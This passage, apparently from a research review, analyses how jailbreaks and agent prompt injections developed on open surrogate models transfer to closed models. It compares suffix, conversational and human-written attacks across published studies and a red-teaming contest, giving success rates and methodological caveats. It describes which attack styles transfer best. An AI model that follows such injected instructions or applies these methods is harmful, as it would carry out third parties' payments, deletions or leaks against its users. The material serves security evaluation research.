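Real models disagree on many inputs, and the proof has nothing to offer about how much transfer to expect between them. Older work on classifiers helps here. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treated the two models' errors as roughly linear for small changes to the input. Let *g*ₛ be the surrogate's gradient, the direction of input change that raises its error fastest, and *g*ₜ the target's. An attack of size ε along *g*ₛ raises the target's error by about

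ε × ‖*g*ₜ‖ × (cosine of the angle between *g*ₛ and *g*ₜ).

An attacker with full access to the target would do damage of ε‖*g*ₜ‖, so the cosine is the share of that damage a surrogate attack achieves. It plays the same role for input-space attacks as *R* does for representation-space attacks. Two models that compute the same function have the same gradients, so the cosine is 1 and the result of Gupta and colleagues follows as a special case.

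The cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but ‖*g*ₜ‖ depends only on the target. The formula can therefore account for attacks that transfer in only one direction, whereas the proof rules them out. Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and found that the target's sensitivity and the alignment of the gradients both mattered. They also identified a third factor, how erratically the surrogate's error varies as the input changes. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of classifiers that don't share weaknesses, proved upper and lower limits on the probability of transfer, both of which rise with the similarity of the gradients.

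This analysis assumes small, smooth changes to the input, such as slight shifts in an image's pixels. Suffix attacks on text swap whole words, so the formula is at best a loose guide to text jailbreaks.

A theory published the same month as that of Gupta and colleagues explains why separately trained models might share weaknesses in the first place. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that networks often represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions. The directions that stand for different concepts then have to overlap, and an attacker can use one concept to disturb another. In their simplest network, with *v*ᵢ as the direction for class *i*, the best way to turn class *j* into class *k* is to change the input evidence for each class *i* in proportion to

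*v*ᵢ · (*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ).

This formula contains only dot products, which a rotation doesn't change, so two networks whose directions differ by a rotation have the same best input attacks. This result is the input half of Gupta and colleagues' argument, derived from a different starting point, and it doesn't require the two networks to be entirely identical.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained tiny networks that compressed seven classes into two internal numbers, and varied how similar the networks were by controlling which classes tended to appear together in the training data. When the classes were unrelated, networks that started from different random values arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes appeared in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When one pattern linked all seven classes, every network arrived at nearly the same arrangement, apart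 from rotation, and 98% transferred.

The 5% figure is a reason not to read too much into the proof. Those networks had learned the same task with over 95% accuracy, and the attacks were on the input, yet they almost never transferred. Agreement on ordinary inputs is evidently not enough, because an attack uses inputs on which the two models may disagree.

The evidence for this theory is less direct for real image classifiers. Networks trained on the same images from different starting points had very similar patterns of overlap, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, though vulnerability can have other causes.

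### Why similar models can still share weaknesses

The claim that attacks on internal representations rarely transfer is compatible with the finding of Angell and colleagues that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations. Their similarity measure depends only on which prompts lie near each other, so rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's whole representation does not affect the score. The two models in the proof would therefore get a perfect similarity score. Text jailbreaks would transfer perfectly between them, but attacks on their internal representations would mostly fail to transfer.

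Gupta and colleagues may have observed this situation. Besides the average cosine, they used a second measure that ignores rotation. Some pairs of independently trained language models scored up to 0.99 on it, although their average cosine was below 0.05. Such pairs may organise texts in much the same way but in different coordinates. However, the comparison used only 100 texts and most pairs scored high, so the second measure may not distinguish models well.

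Some researchers believe that the representations of large models are converging, and Gupta and colleagues speculate that representation-space attacks might therefore transfer widely one day. Their proof implies that the models' representations would have to converge in their coordinates too. If models converge only in which inputs they treat as alike, input-space attacks should transfer more easily, but representation-space attacks should not.

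Knowing that a text jailbreak acts on the input is also not enough to predict whether it will transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the similarity study, reports that jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character transfer far more often than those written in cipher, though both act on the input. The paper suggests that role-play uses representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

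### Safety training and filters

Two models can represent a request in the same way and still differ on whether to refuse it. In the proof's terms, they would share *φ* but have different readouts *w*, so even an input-space attack could affect them very differently. The push away from refusal that Ball and colleagues measured is also relative to each model's own refusal direction. Movement at right angles to that direction mattered less, and how much it mattered varied between models. A suffix can therefore work on two models with different refusal directions if it pushes each one far enough away from refusal. Safety training can change how large a push is needed, and the proof has no term for that.

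The theory also leaves out the API layer. If a service runs a safeguard classifier, outsiders query the model and the classifier together, and even a perfect copy of the model would not compute the same function.

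## Text jailbreaks replayed on closed models

Only a test on the live service can show how often a jailbreak prepared on an open model gets past both a closed model and the filters around it. Researchers published at least seven such tests of text jailbreaks in 2026, with success rates from 0% to nearly 100%. The tests differ in their targets, requests, judges and counting rules, so the range means little by itself.

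### The 2023 suffix attack

The best-known test is in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Providers have since replaced every closed model it covered. The researchers used an automated search to find suffixes, short pieces of text added to the end of a prompt, that made open models more likely to comply with any of 25 forbidden requests. They developed two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco together. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent the combined prompts to five closed models.

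| Closed model (2023) | Request alone | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's headline rates use the same measure as the last column, which counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, the fourth being the other three joined together. PaLM 2 had even more chances to fail because the team checked eight answers to each prompt.

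Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues thought this might explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5, and suggested testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. Angell and colleagues later found that training an open surrogate on an open target's harmless answers improved transfer. Claude 2's near-immunity may have had a different cause, since Claude's chat website, though not its API, seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before the model answered.

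Before publishing, the team shared its results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected the paper's examples to stop working. Outsiders can't see what the companies then changed. Blocking a few known strings would not have stopped new ones, and the transfer to GPT-3.5 still worked when Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment.

### Suffixes on newer models

Suffixes of this kind rarely work on later models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attacks on several generations of models under one protocol. On a single try, suffixes from the 2023 method succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o (released in 2024) and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Two other suffix attacks succeeded 88% and 92% of the time on GPT-3.5, but no more than 13% on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.

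A better method of searching for suffixes helped mainly on the oldest model. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) prepared one suffix on Vicuna 7B that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for a suffix from the 2023 method. On three other models from 2023 and 2024, the new suffix succeeded on 8% of requests (GPT-4 Turbo), 6% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 4% (Gemini 2 Flash).

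Every rate in that test is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a set of 50 requests, so 4% would be two successes. The team had used 25 of those requests to prepare the suffix, while Zou and colleagues tested theirs only on new ones. This overlap may have inflated the 82%. It also makes the low rates on the other models more convincing, since the suffix failed there even on some of the requests used to prepare it.

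*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, with 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A transferred suffix of the 2023 type succeeded on 31% of requests to GPT-4.1 and none to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 answered 16% of the requests without any attack, so the suffix added only about 15 percentage points.

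Two attacks that don't rely on transfer also failed on GPT-5. These query-based attacks, which rewrite a prompt after each refusal, succeeded on 41% and 43% of requests to GPT-4.1 but 0% of requests to GPT-5.

The team's own strongest method adds a few readable words to the request, using Vicuna 7B as the surrogate. It succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 19% of those to GPT-5, compared with an average of 99.7% on 26 open models. The GPT-5 figure comes from the best of four versions the team tried on GPT-5 itself. The other three scored 2%, 16% and 17%. An attacker who had never queried GPT-5 would not have known which version to use.

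### Conversations and other readable attacks

The highest success rates on recent closed models come from attacks in ordinary language. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) searched automatically for invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request. It used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, both as the surrogate and as the judge that scored each answer from 0 to 5. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with modest extra research, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could use.

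The team took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on the surrogate, from a search covering 50 HarmBench requests, and replayed them unchanged on five closed models. On GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 28 of the 40 scored at least 4. On Claude Opus 4.7, only 7 did, and 26 scored 0. The highest score was much rarer on all five models; 7 conversations reached it on GPT-5 and 3 on Opus 4.7.

In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) generated readable prompts with an open diffusion language model, which fills in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. They steered it away from text that activated the surrogate's refusal mechanism. For each request, they sent five prompts to the target and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. Even against Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant target, the attack succeeded on 52% of 1,000 requests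 from one collection and 32% of 100 requests from another.

Access to the surrogate's internals explains only part of this success. In a separate test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the full method succeeded on 84 of 100 requests, and a version without guidance from the surrogate's internals still succeeded on 53.

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts on Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model from 2024, and sent them to models from 13 families. They prepared two sets of attacks with different search goals. The set that was generally weaker when aimed directly at a model transferred better to every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, its transfer rate was 25.5%, compared with 16.1% for the other set. An attack's strength on the surrogate therefore does not always predict its success on other models, although Angell and colleagues found it a useful guide among similar open models.

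An attacker can also use a surrogate to choose among existing jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) used a learning algorithm to find by trial which of 70 known jailbreaks worked best on Llama 3.1 8B. In a preliminary test on Grok, xAI's closed model, attacks chosen using what the algorithm had learned succeeded 21% of the time. The study did not optimise any new text on the surrogate, so this result supports a weaker claim than the others do. It suggests that jailbreaks that do well on a small open model are sometimes worth trying on a closed one.

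### The 2026 results side by side

The table gives the main result of each study whose full set-up is known. If a study tested several methods, the table gives the strongest result or the average, as marked.

| Study | Surrogate | Requests | Judge and counting rule | Rate on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Apparently 50, half of them used in preparation | Keyword check, then GPT-4 Turbo, then people | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82%, GPT-4 Turbo 8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6%, Gemini 2 Flash 4% |
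| Lian and colleagues (strongest method) | Vicuna 7B | 300 | Keyword check, then a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | GPT-4.1 47%, GPT-5 19% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | 40 conversations with the top score on the surrogate | gpt-oss-120B, score of 4 or 5 | GPT-4o mini 90%, GPT-5 70%, Gemini 3 Flash 70%, Claude Opus 4.7 17.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 15% |
| Shukla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Small preliminary test | Gemma 3 27B | Grok 21% |
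| Dumitrescu and colleagues | Open diffusion model | 1,000 | Qwen3Guard 4B, any of five prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 74%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71%, GPT-5.4 Nano 70%, Claude Haiku 4.5 52% |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues | Open diffusion model | 100 from another collection | Qwen3Guard 4B, any of five prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 71%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 68%, GPT-5.4 Nano 57%, Claude Haiku 4.5 32% |
| Wu and colleagues (average of two sets) | Qwen 2.5 14B | The study's own benchmark | A separate judge model with a fixed threshold | Gemini 3 Pro 48%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36%, GPT-5.1 33%, GPT-4.1 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21%, Claude Opus 4.5 18% |

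Dumitrescu and colleagues also list DeepSeek V4 Flash as proprietary, with rates of 77% and 71%.

### Why the rates differ so much

Differences in method can change the success rate a lot, even when the type of attack and the target are the same. For suffixes of the 2023 type on GPT-3.5, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports 98% and Xu and colleagues report 30%. The suffixes and the exact version of GPT-3.5 may have differed, but the gap is still a reason not to read much into a difference of 20 or 30 points between studies.

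Success also depends heavily on the target model. Lian and colleagues sent the same requests to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and every attack they could run on both did worse on GPT-5. But newer models are not always more resistant. In the study by Wu and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and slightly more often on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-4.1.

Claude models had the lowest rates in all three 2026 studies in the table that compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But another attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, labelled "adaptive", succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it had several tries, compared with 9% of those to GPT-4o.

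On recent models, readable attacks have worked better than meaningless suffixes. On GPT-5, the success rate was 0% for a transferred suffix, 19% for a few readable words and 70% for a replayed conversation. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 4% for the suffix from Xu and colleagues and 83% for the prompts from Dumitrescu and colleagues. Meaningless suffixes may do worse because they depend on quirks of the model they were prepared on, while a readable story or conversation relies on meanings that every capable model has learned.

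Readable jailbreaks can still fail. Lian and colleagues also tried well-known jailbreaks written by people, which succeeded on only 4% of requests to GPT-4.1 and none to GPT-5. With no attack, GPT-4.1 answered 16% of requests. Providers may have trained their models to recognise jailbreaks that circulate publicly, so that adding one makes a refusal more likely.

Attack success rates depend partly on the prompts researchers start with. Shukla and colleagues found that 15 open models gave harmful answers to an average of 44% of their test requests without any jailbreak. Without the same figure for Grok, we can't tell how much of its 21% the jailbreaks added. Wu and colleagues started with prompts that were already jailbreaks, which succeeded 16% to 40% of the time on open models of 6 to 9 billion parameters before any optimisation. Some of the success on closed models may therefore come from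 the starting prompts rather than the optimisation.

Changing the collection of requests lowered the attack's success rate from 52% to 32% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 70% to 57% on GPT-5.4 Nano, but hardly changed it on the two Gemini models. The attack therefore worked at least half the time on every closed model with the first collection, but not with the second.

Different judge models can produce very different success rates for the same answers. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tests whether an attack developed on earlier models still works on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For one version of the attack, the success rate was 8% with GPT-4 as the judge and 50% with Llama Guard. For another version, the rates were 38% and 36%.

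Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues judged their results with gpt-oss-120B, which had also guided their search. The search kept whatever the model scored highly, so it may have favoured conversations whose answers the model rates as more harmful than an expert would. The team lists judge bias as a limitation and leaves human checks to future work. The results also depend on the threshold, since requiring a score of 5 cuts GPT-5's rate from 70% to 17.5%.

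Selection raises rates further. The 40 replayed conversations had all earned the top score on the surrogate, so the 70% is the share of successful surrogate attacks that carry over to GPT-5. It does not include requests for which the search found nothing good enough to replay. If the 40 conversations covered 40 different requests and the other ten counted as failures, GPT-5's rate would fall to 56%. (Even the number of conversations is slightly unclear, since the paper also reports that the search reached the top score on 36 of the 50 requests.)

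Dumitrescu and colleagues did not discard requests in this way, but they gave each one five chances. If *p* is the average success rate of a single prompt and *A* is the share of requests on which at least one of the five worked, then

*A* / 5 ≤ *p* ≤ *A*.

The lower limit applies if no request had more than one successful prompt, and the upper limit applies if all five prompts always succeeded or failed together. *A* was 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a single prompt worked between about 10% and 52% of the time.

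### Which comparisons are fair

Comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Lian and colleagues used the same requests and judge throughout, so their results are good evidence that GPT-5's service resisted these attacks better than GPT-4.1's did. The results are also evidence that readable additions transferred better than a 2023-style suffix, although the choice among four versions on GPT-5 favoured the new method.

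The comparison between providers in *ContextualJailbreak* is also fair, because all five closed models were given the same 40 conversations and scored by the same judge. Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% range is about 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and 9% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by one conversation, which is far too little to support the paper's conclusion that a larger Claude model is no safer than a smaller one.

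OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5, so the two may share training data or methods that helped the attacks transfer. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the same 70% rate, so a shared developer can't be the whole explanation. A fair test would take attacks from another company's surrogate and replay them on the same targets.

The table's rates for the diffusion method and the method Lian and colleagues used are not directly comparable, so the diffusion method's higher minimum (32% against 19%) does not show that it is stronger. Dumitrescu and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, and their OpenAI target was the small GPT-5.4 Nano. The requests, the judges and the number of attempts also differed. The same caution applies to the 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has no bearing on current models, and to the single figure for Grok.

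### Refusals, filters and silent changes

Some teams tried to explain their failures, although outsiders can rarely tell a model's refusal from a filter's block. Lian and colleagues attribute much of their low success on GPT-5 to Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter, they report, often blocked harmful answers that GPT-5 had begun. But the error message they reproduce gives the prompt as the reason for the block, so it does not show that the model had started to comply.

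Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training for Claude's many refusals, but a filter in front of the model could have produced the same scores. Wu and colleagues suggest deployment safeguards, filtering, model size and safety training as possible reasons for the low attack success rates on Claude, and note that their experiments do not separate these factors.

A customer who reaches the same model through a service with weaker filters would lose any protection that came from the original filter but keep the protection that came from training.

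Providers can also change a service without telling anyone. Shukla and colleagues saw Grok's rate vary considerably with the settings and the time of day, which is one reason they put off a full audit. *For Research Purpose Only* reports that its attack was much less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol than on the models in the original tests. By then the team had disclosed the attack to providers and OpenAI had updated its models, so the drop may be due to a specific patch, better general safety or both.

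### The flagships of autumn 2026

No published study appears to have tested text jailbreaks transferred from open surrogates to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Many of the closed models in the 2026 studies were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Others were several releases old when the studies appeared. The results on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro come closest to a test of a current flagship, and each comes from only one study.

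Tests of other kinds of attack give some idea of how well newer flagships resist jailbreaks in general. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as jailbreaks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If transferred attacks follow the same pattern, an average over closed models would hide large differences between them.

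*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes an attack that, like a transferred one, sends a persuasive prompt once and does not use the answer to revise it. It succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Claude Fable 5, counting only answers that at least four of five judges called harmful. On the later Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 7.63% of attempts. A small update within one model family can therefore raise the success rate of a simple attack, so the low rate on Fable 5 does not guarantee a low rate on Fable 5.2.

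## Hijacking closed agents with attacks found on open ones

A successful prompt injection makes an agent take an action chosen by a third party, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or leaking a document, whereas the jailbreaks in the last section produced text for the attacker to read.

Someone who hides instructions in an email usually can't watch the victim's agent read it, so they have little chance to correct a failed attempt. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) therefore expect a realistic attacker to prepare the text in advance, on other models and tasks. The attacker could use an open-weight model for this, or open an ordinary account and practise on the closed model that the victim's agent uses. The value of an open surrogate depends on how much less often attacks succeed when the attacker develops them without testing them on the target model.

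### Injections optimised on a small Qwen model

Hofer and colleagues worked in AgentDojo, a test environment where an agent uses simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal.

The team searched on Qwen3-4B for tailored injections, each meant for one known task pair, and universal injections, which had to work across many pairs. To measure transfer, the team took 20 task pairs for which the search had produced working injections and replayed those injections unchanged on seven other models. The design allowed 24 runs per pair on each model, six for each of four searches. The rates below are shares of runs.

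| Target | Tailored injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Universal injections kept about three-quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, while tailored ones kept 40%. An injection that has to work across many tasks probably depends less on the details of any one task, which may also help it work on a new model.

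Some of the success within the Qwen family may not be due to the optimised text. Chen and colleagues report that stating the attacker's goal plainly, without optimised text, worked 11.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B. Without the same figure for the larger Qwen models, we can't tell how much the optimisation contributed to the 22% to 36% success rates.

The team's choice of task pairs raised all the rates. Tailored injections worked on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time across all 80 pairs, compared with 61.3% on the chosen 20. A real attacker would make a similar choice, because they could discard failures on a private surrogate without consequence.

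Gemini's 7.7% (about 37 of 480 runs) looks like an exception, and Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more weaknesses with Qwen than the other closed models do. The evidence for this is thin because the universal injections came from only four searches, and most of the successes could be due to one injection that happened to work well on Gemini.

The team concludes that differences in architecture and training limit transfer more than size does, since the injections still worked on much larger Qwen models. However, the closed targets came from other developers and were also probably much harder to hijack by any method, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also used only one small surrogate, Qwen3-4B, so it doesn't show whether an open model from the target's own developer would have done better.

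GPT-5 often resisted by asking the user for more details instead of acting, even when the injection told it not to ask. Chen and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 do the same. AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once, so a question counts as a failed attack in these tests. The tests can't measure how often a busy user would have told the agent to go ahead.

### Searching on GPT-5 itself

Hofer and colleagues ran a query-based search on GPT-5 in which tailored injections succeeded in 4.5% of runs and universal ones in 4.7%. But the tailored injections succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the 80 task pairs, compared with 30% for the universal ones.

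The universal injections succeeded in 4.7% of runs and breached 30% of the pairs, with 24 runs per pair. If the successes had been spread evenly, they would have breached about two-thirds of the pairs, so GPT-5 was repeatedly vulnerable on some tasks and apparently safe on most. The injections breached 24 of 60 pairs (40%) in three of the domains but none in travel, the one domain that the team had left out of the search. Even access to the target therefore did not produce an injection that worked on a new kind of task.

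### Smaller closed models as surrogates

The surrogate can also be a closed model. An attacker can prepare an injection on a developer's small, cheap model and then use it on the same developer's larger one. This might let the attacker exploit similarities between models in the same family, like those seen in Qwen.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks on an agent's long-term memory that were prepared on GPT-5-mini and replayed unchanged on GPT-5. Their success depended heavily on the memory system. When the agent retrieved relevant passages from its stored records, the success rate fell only from 80% on GPT-5-mini to 70% on GPT-5. With Mem0, a different memory tool, it fell from 85% to 0%. The paper attributes this difference to some memory systems requiring more precisely formatted injections, which an attacker can only get right by working on the target. Every rate is a multiple of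 5%, which suggests as few as 20 test cases, but a drop from 85% to 0% is too large to be chance.

Chen and colleagues prepared injections on GPT-5-nano and replayed them on other closed models. On a set of banking tasks where the attacker's goal was always the same, the injections worked 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini but only 7.9% on GPT-4.1 nano, though OpenAI made all three models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash they worked 1.7% of the time.

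On a second set of eight task pairs from several domains, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 55.8%, more than 30 times the rate on the first set with the same method and target. Eight pairs are too few for a reliable average. The agent also completed only 6.7% of the users' own tasks under these attacks, down from 50% without them. Many users would therefore have noticed that something was wrong.

### A public contest with 13 models

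Automated searches find only some of the attacks that people can think of. Dziemian and colleagues studied a contest with human attackers instead. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operated a computer through its screen.

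In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. The condition on the message lowers the success rates, particularly for Claude Opus 4.5. Only 23.7% of the attacks that got Opus to carry out the harmful action also met the requirements for its message. Counting harmful actions alone would raise its success rate from 0.5% of attempts to about 2%.

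Other rules helped the attackers. Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. The team therefore treats its rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection.

The 2,679 successful attacks that the team reran afterwards included up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. The reruns covered all 13 models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with thinking switched off. ("Thinking" here means a stretch of reasoning that a model writes before it answers.)

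### From open models to closed ones

Four of the 13 contest models were open-weight, and 957 of the 2,679 attacks came from them: 276 from Qwen3 VL, 253 from DeepSeek V3.1, 217 from SecAlign 70B and 211 from Kimi K2. Meta trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection.

Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were the two strongest Claude models. The table compares these attacks with ones found on more robust models.

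| Model the attacks had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun on the same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

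Attacks from DeepSeek, SecAlign and Kimi K2 also did poorly on Opus. Across the whole collection, 2.5% of attacks, or about 67, succeeded on Opus. At least 22 of these had already succeeded on Opus, and at least 18 others had succeeded on Sonnet. That leaves fewer than 30 successes from all other sources, so at most about 3% of the 957 attacks from open models worked on Opus.

None of Qwen3 VL's attacks succeeded in 276 trials on Opus 4.5, which is strong evidence that their true success rate is low. If it were even 2%, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 1%. But other attacks did hijack Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which attacks described as "very strong" succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

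Other closed models were much easier targets than the Claude models. The full collection of attacks succeeded 51% of the time on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 53% and 30% on two open models, Qwen3 VL and Kimi K2 with thinking. A closed model can be as vulnerable as an open one. The attacks succeeded only 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

These results help answer the question the Qwen3-4B experiment left open. Attacks from Qwen3 VL often worked on other developers' models if those models were generally vulnerable. So the target's robustness seems to be a bigger barrier than being from a different model family, at least for attacks written by people. Text found by automated search may be more closely tied to one family.

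In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on earlier contests, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. An average transfer rate hides the differences between target models. For an attacker who has only open models, the choice of closed target matters far more than the average.

### Why strong models might yield better attacks

Dziemian and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the kind of weakness each attack exploits. They think an attack that overcomes strong safety training probably exploits something fundamental in how language models follow instructions, a weakness other models share. Attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies, which better-trained models have learned to ignore. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) concludes that someone who can hijack the most robust model can probably hijack all of them.

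The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped plan the analysis, also reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, "but not the other way around". Its report uses the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

Hofer and colleagues saw something similar in their own experiments. Injections that simply claimed authority often hijacked Qwen3-4B on the first try but largely failed on GPT-5. The few injections that worked on GPT-5 were of a different kind. An attacker who practised only on Qwen3-4B would have had no reason to look beyond claims of authority.

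Some asymmetry would appear even if all models had the same kind of weakness. Suppose that people try the same pool of attacks on two models, A and B. The attacks that beat both are the same set whichever model comes first, so

P(beats B | beats A) / P(beats A | beats B) = P(beats B) / P(beats A).

The left side compares transfer in the two directions, and the right side is the ratio of the two models' success rates. In the contest, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time on Opus. If both rates had come from the same pool of attacks, transfer from Opus to Gemini would have been 17 times as common as transfer from Gemini to Opus, whatever the reason for Opus's robustness.

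A simpler explanation than the team's would therefore also fit. Attacks may differ only in strength, so that one strong enough to beat the hardest model will also beat the others. The same explanation may account for why suffixes transfer only one way between open models.

The attacks that beat Opus also had high success rates on every other model, which is better evidence than the asymmetry. On Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, at least 44% of them worked, compared with 16% of the whole collection. They were clearly better than average, though this doesn't establish that they exploited a more fundamental weakness.

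### Weak points in the contest evidence

Participants moved freely between models, so a person could find an idea that worked on an easy model, refine it on several others and then beat Opus with it. The contest would record this as an attack on Opus, even though the participant had in effect developed it on the models used to test transfer. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates. It also makes it harder to tell which attacks were found on open models, because some ideas behind the Opus attacks may have started on Qwen3 VL or DeepSeek.

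The attacks were not independent of one another either. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person produced a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The 44 attacks on Opus could reflect the methods of just a few people.

The scenarios may also have favoured the Opus attacks. Participants hijacked Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and any model may be easy to hijack in those 13. The attacks on Qwen3 VL must cover at least 31 scenarios, since the collection has at most nine per scenario. Many of them therefore come from scenarios in which nobody hijacked Opus. A fairer test would compare the two sets of attacks within the same scenarios.

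Attacks that had succeeded often failed when the team reran them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models and several of the weaker ones, up to half of the reruns failed. Apart from these reruns, the team tried each attack only once per model, so one failure is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work on that model. The success rates for whole groups of attacks are still informative.

The team released 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had not worked on any closed model, and Dziemian describes them as safe to publish for that reason. But an attack that works one time in ten on some closed model would fail a single trial 90% of the time, so a few of the 95 may occasionally work on a closed model. If these 95 were the only Qwen3 VL attacks that failed on every closed model, the other 181 each worked on at least one.

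Thinking was off for every contest model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. On Kimi K2, the one model tested both ways, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B likewise did slightly better than the ordinary one. Many closed agents might therefore be harder to hijack in practice than they were in the contest. The benefit of thinking may be small, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had it on and was still the easiest model to hijack.

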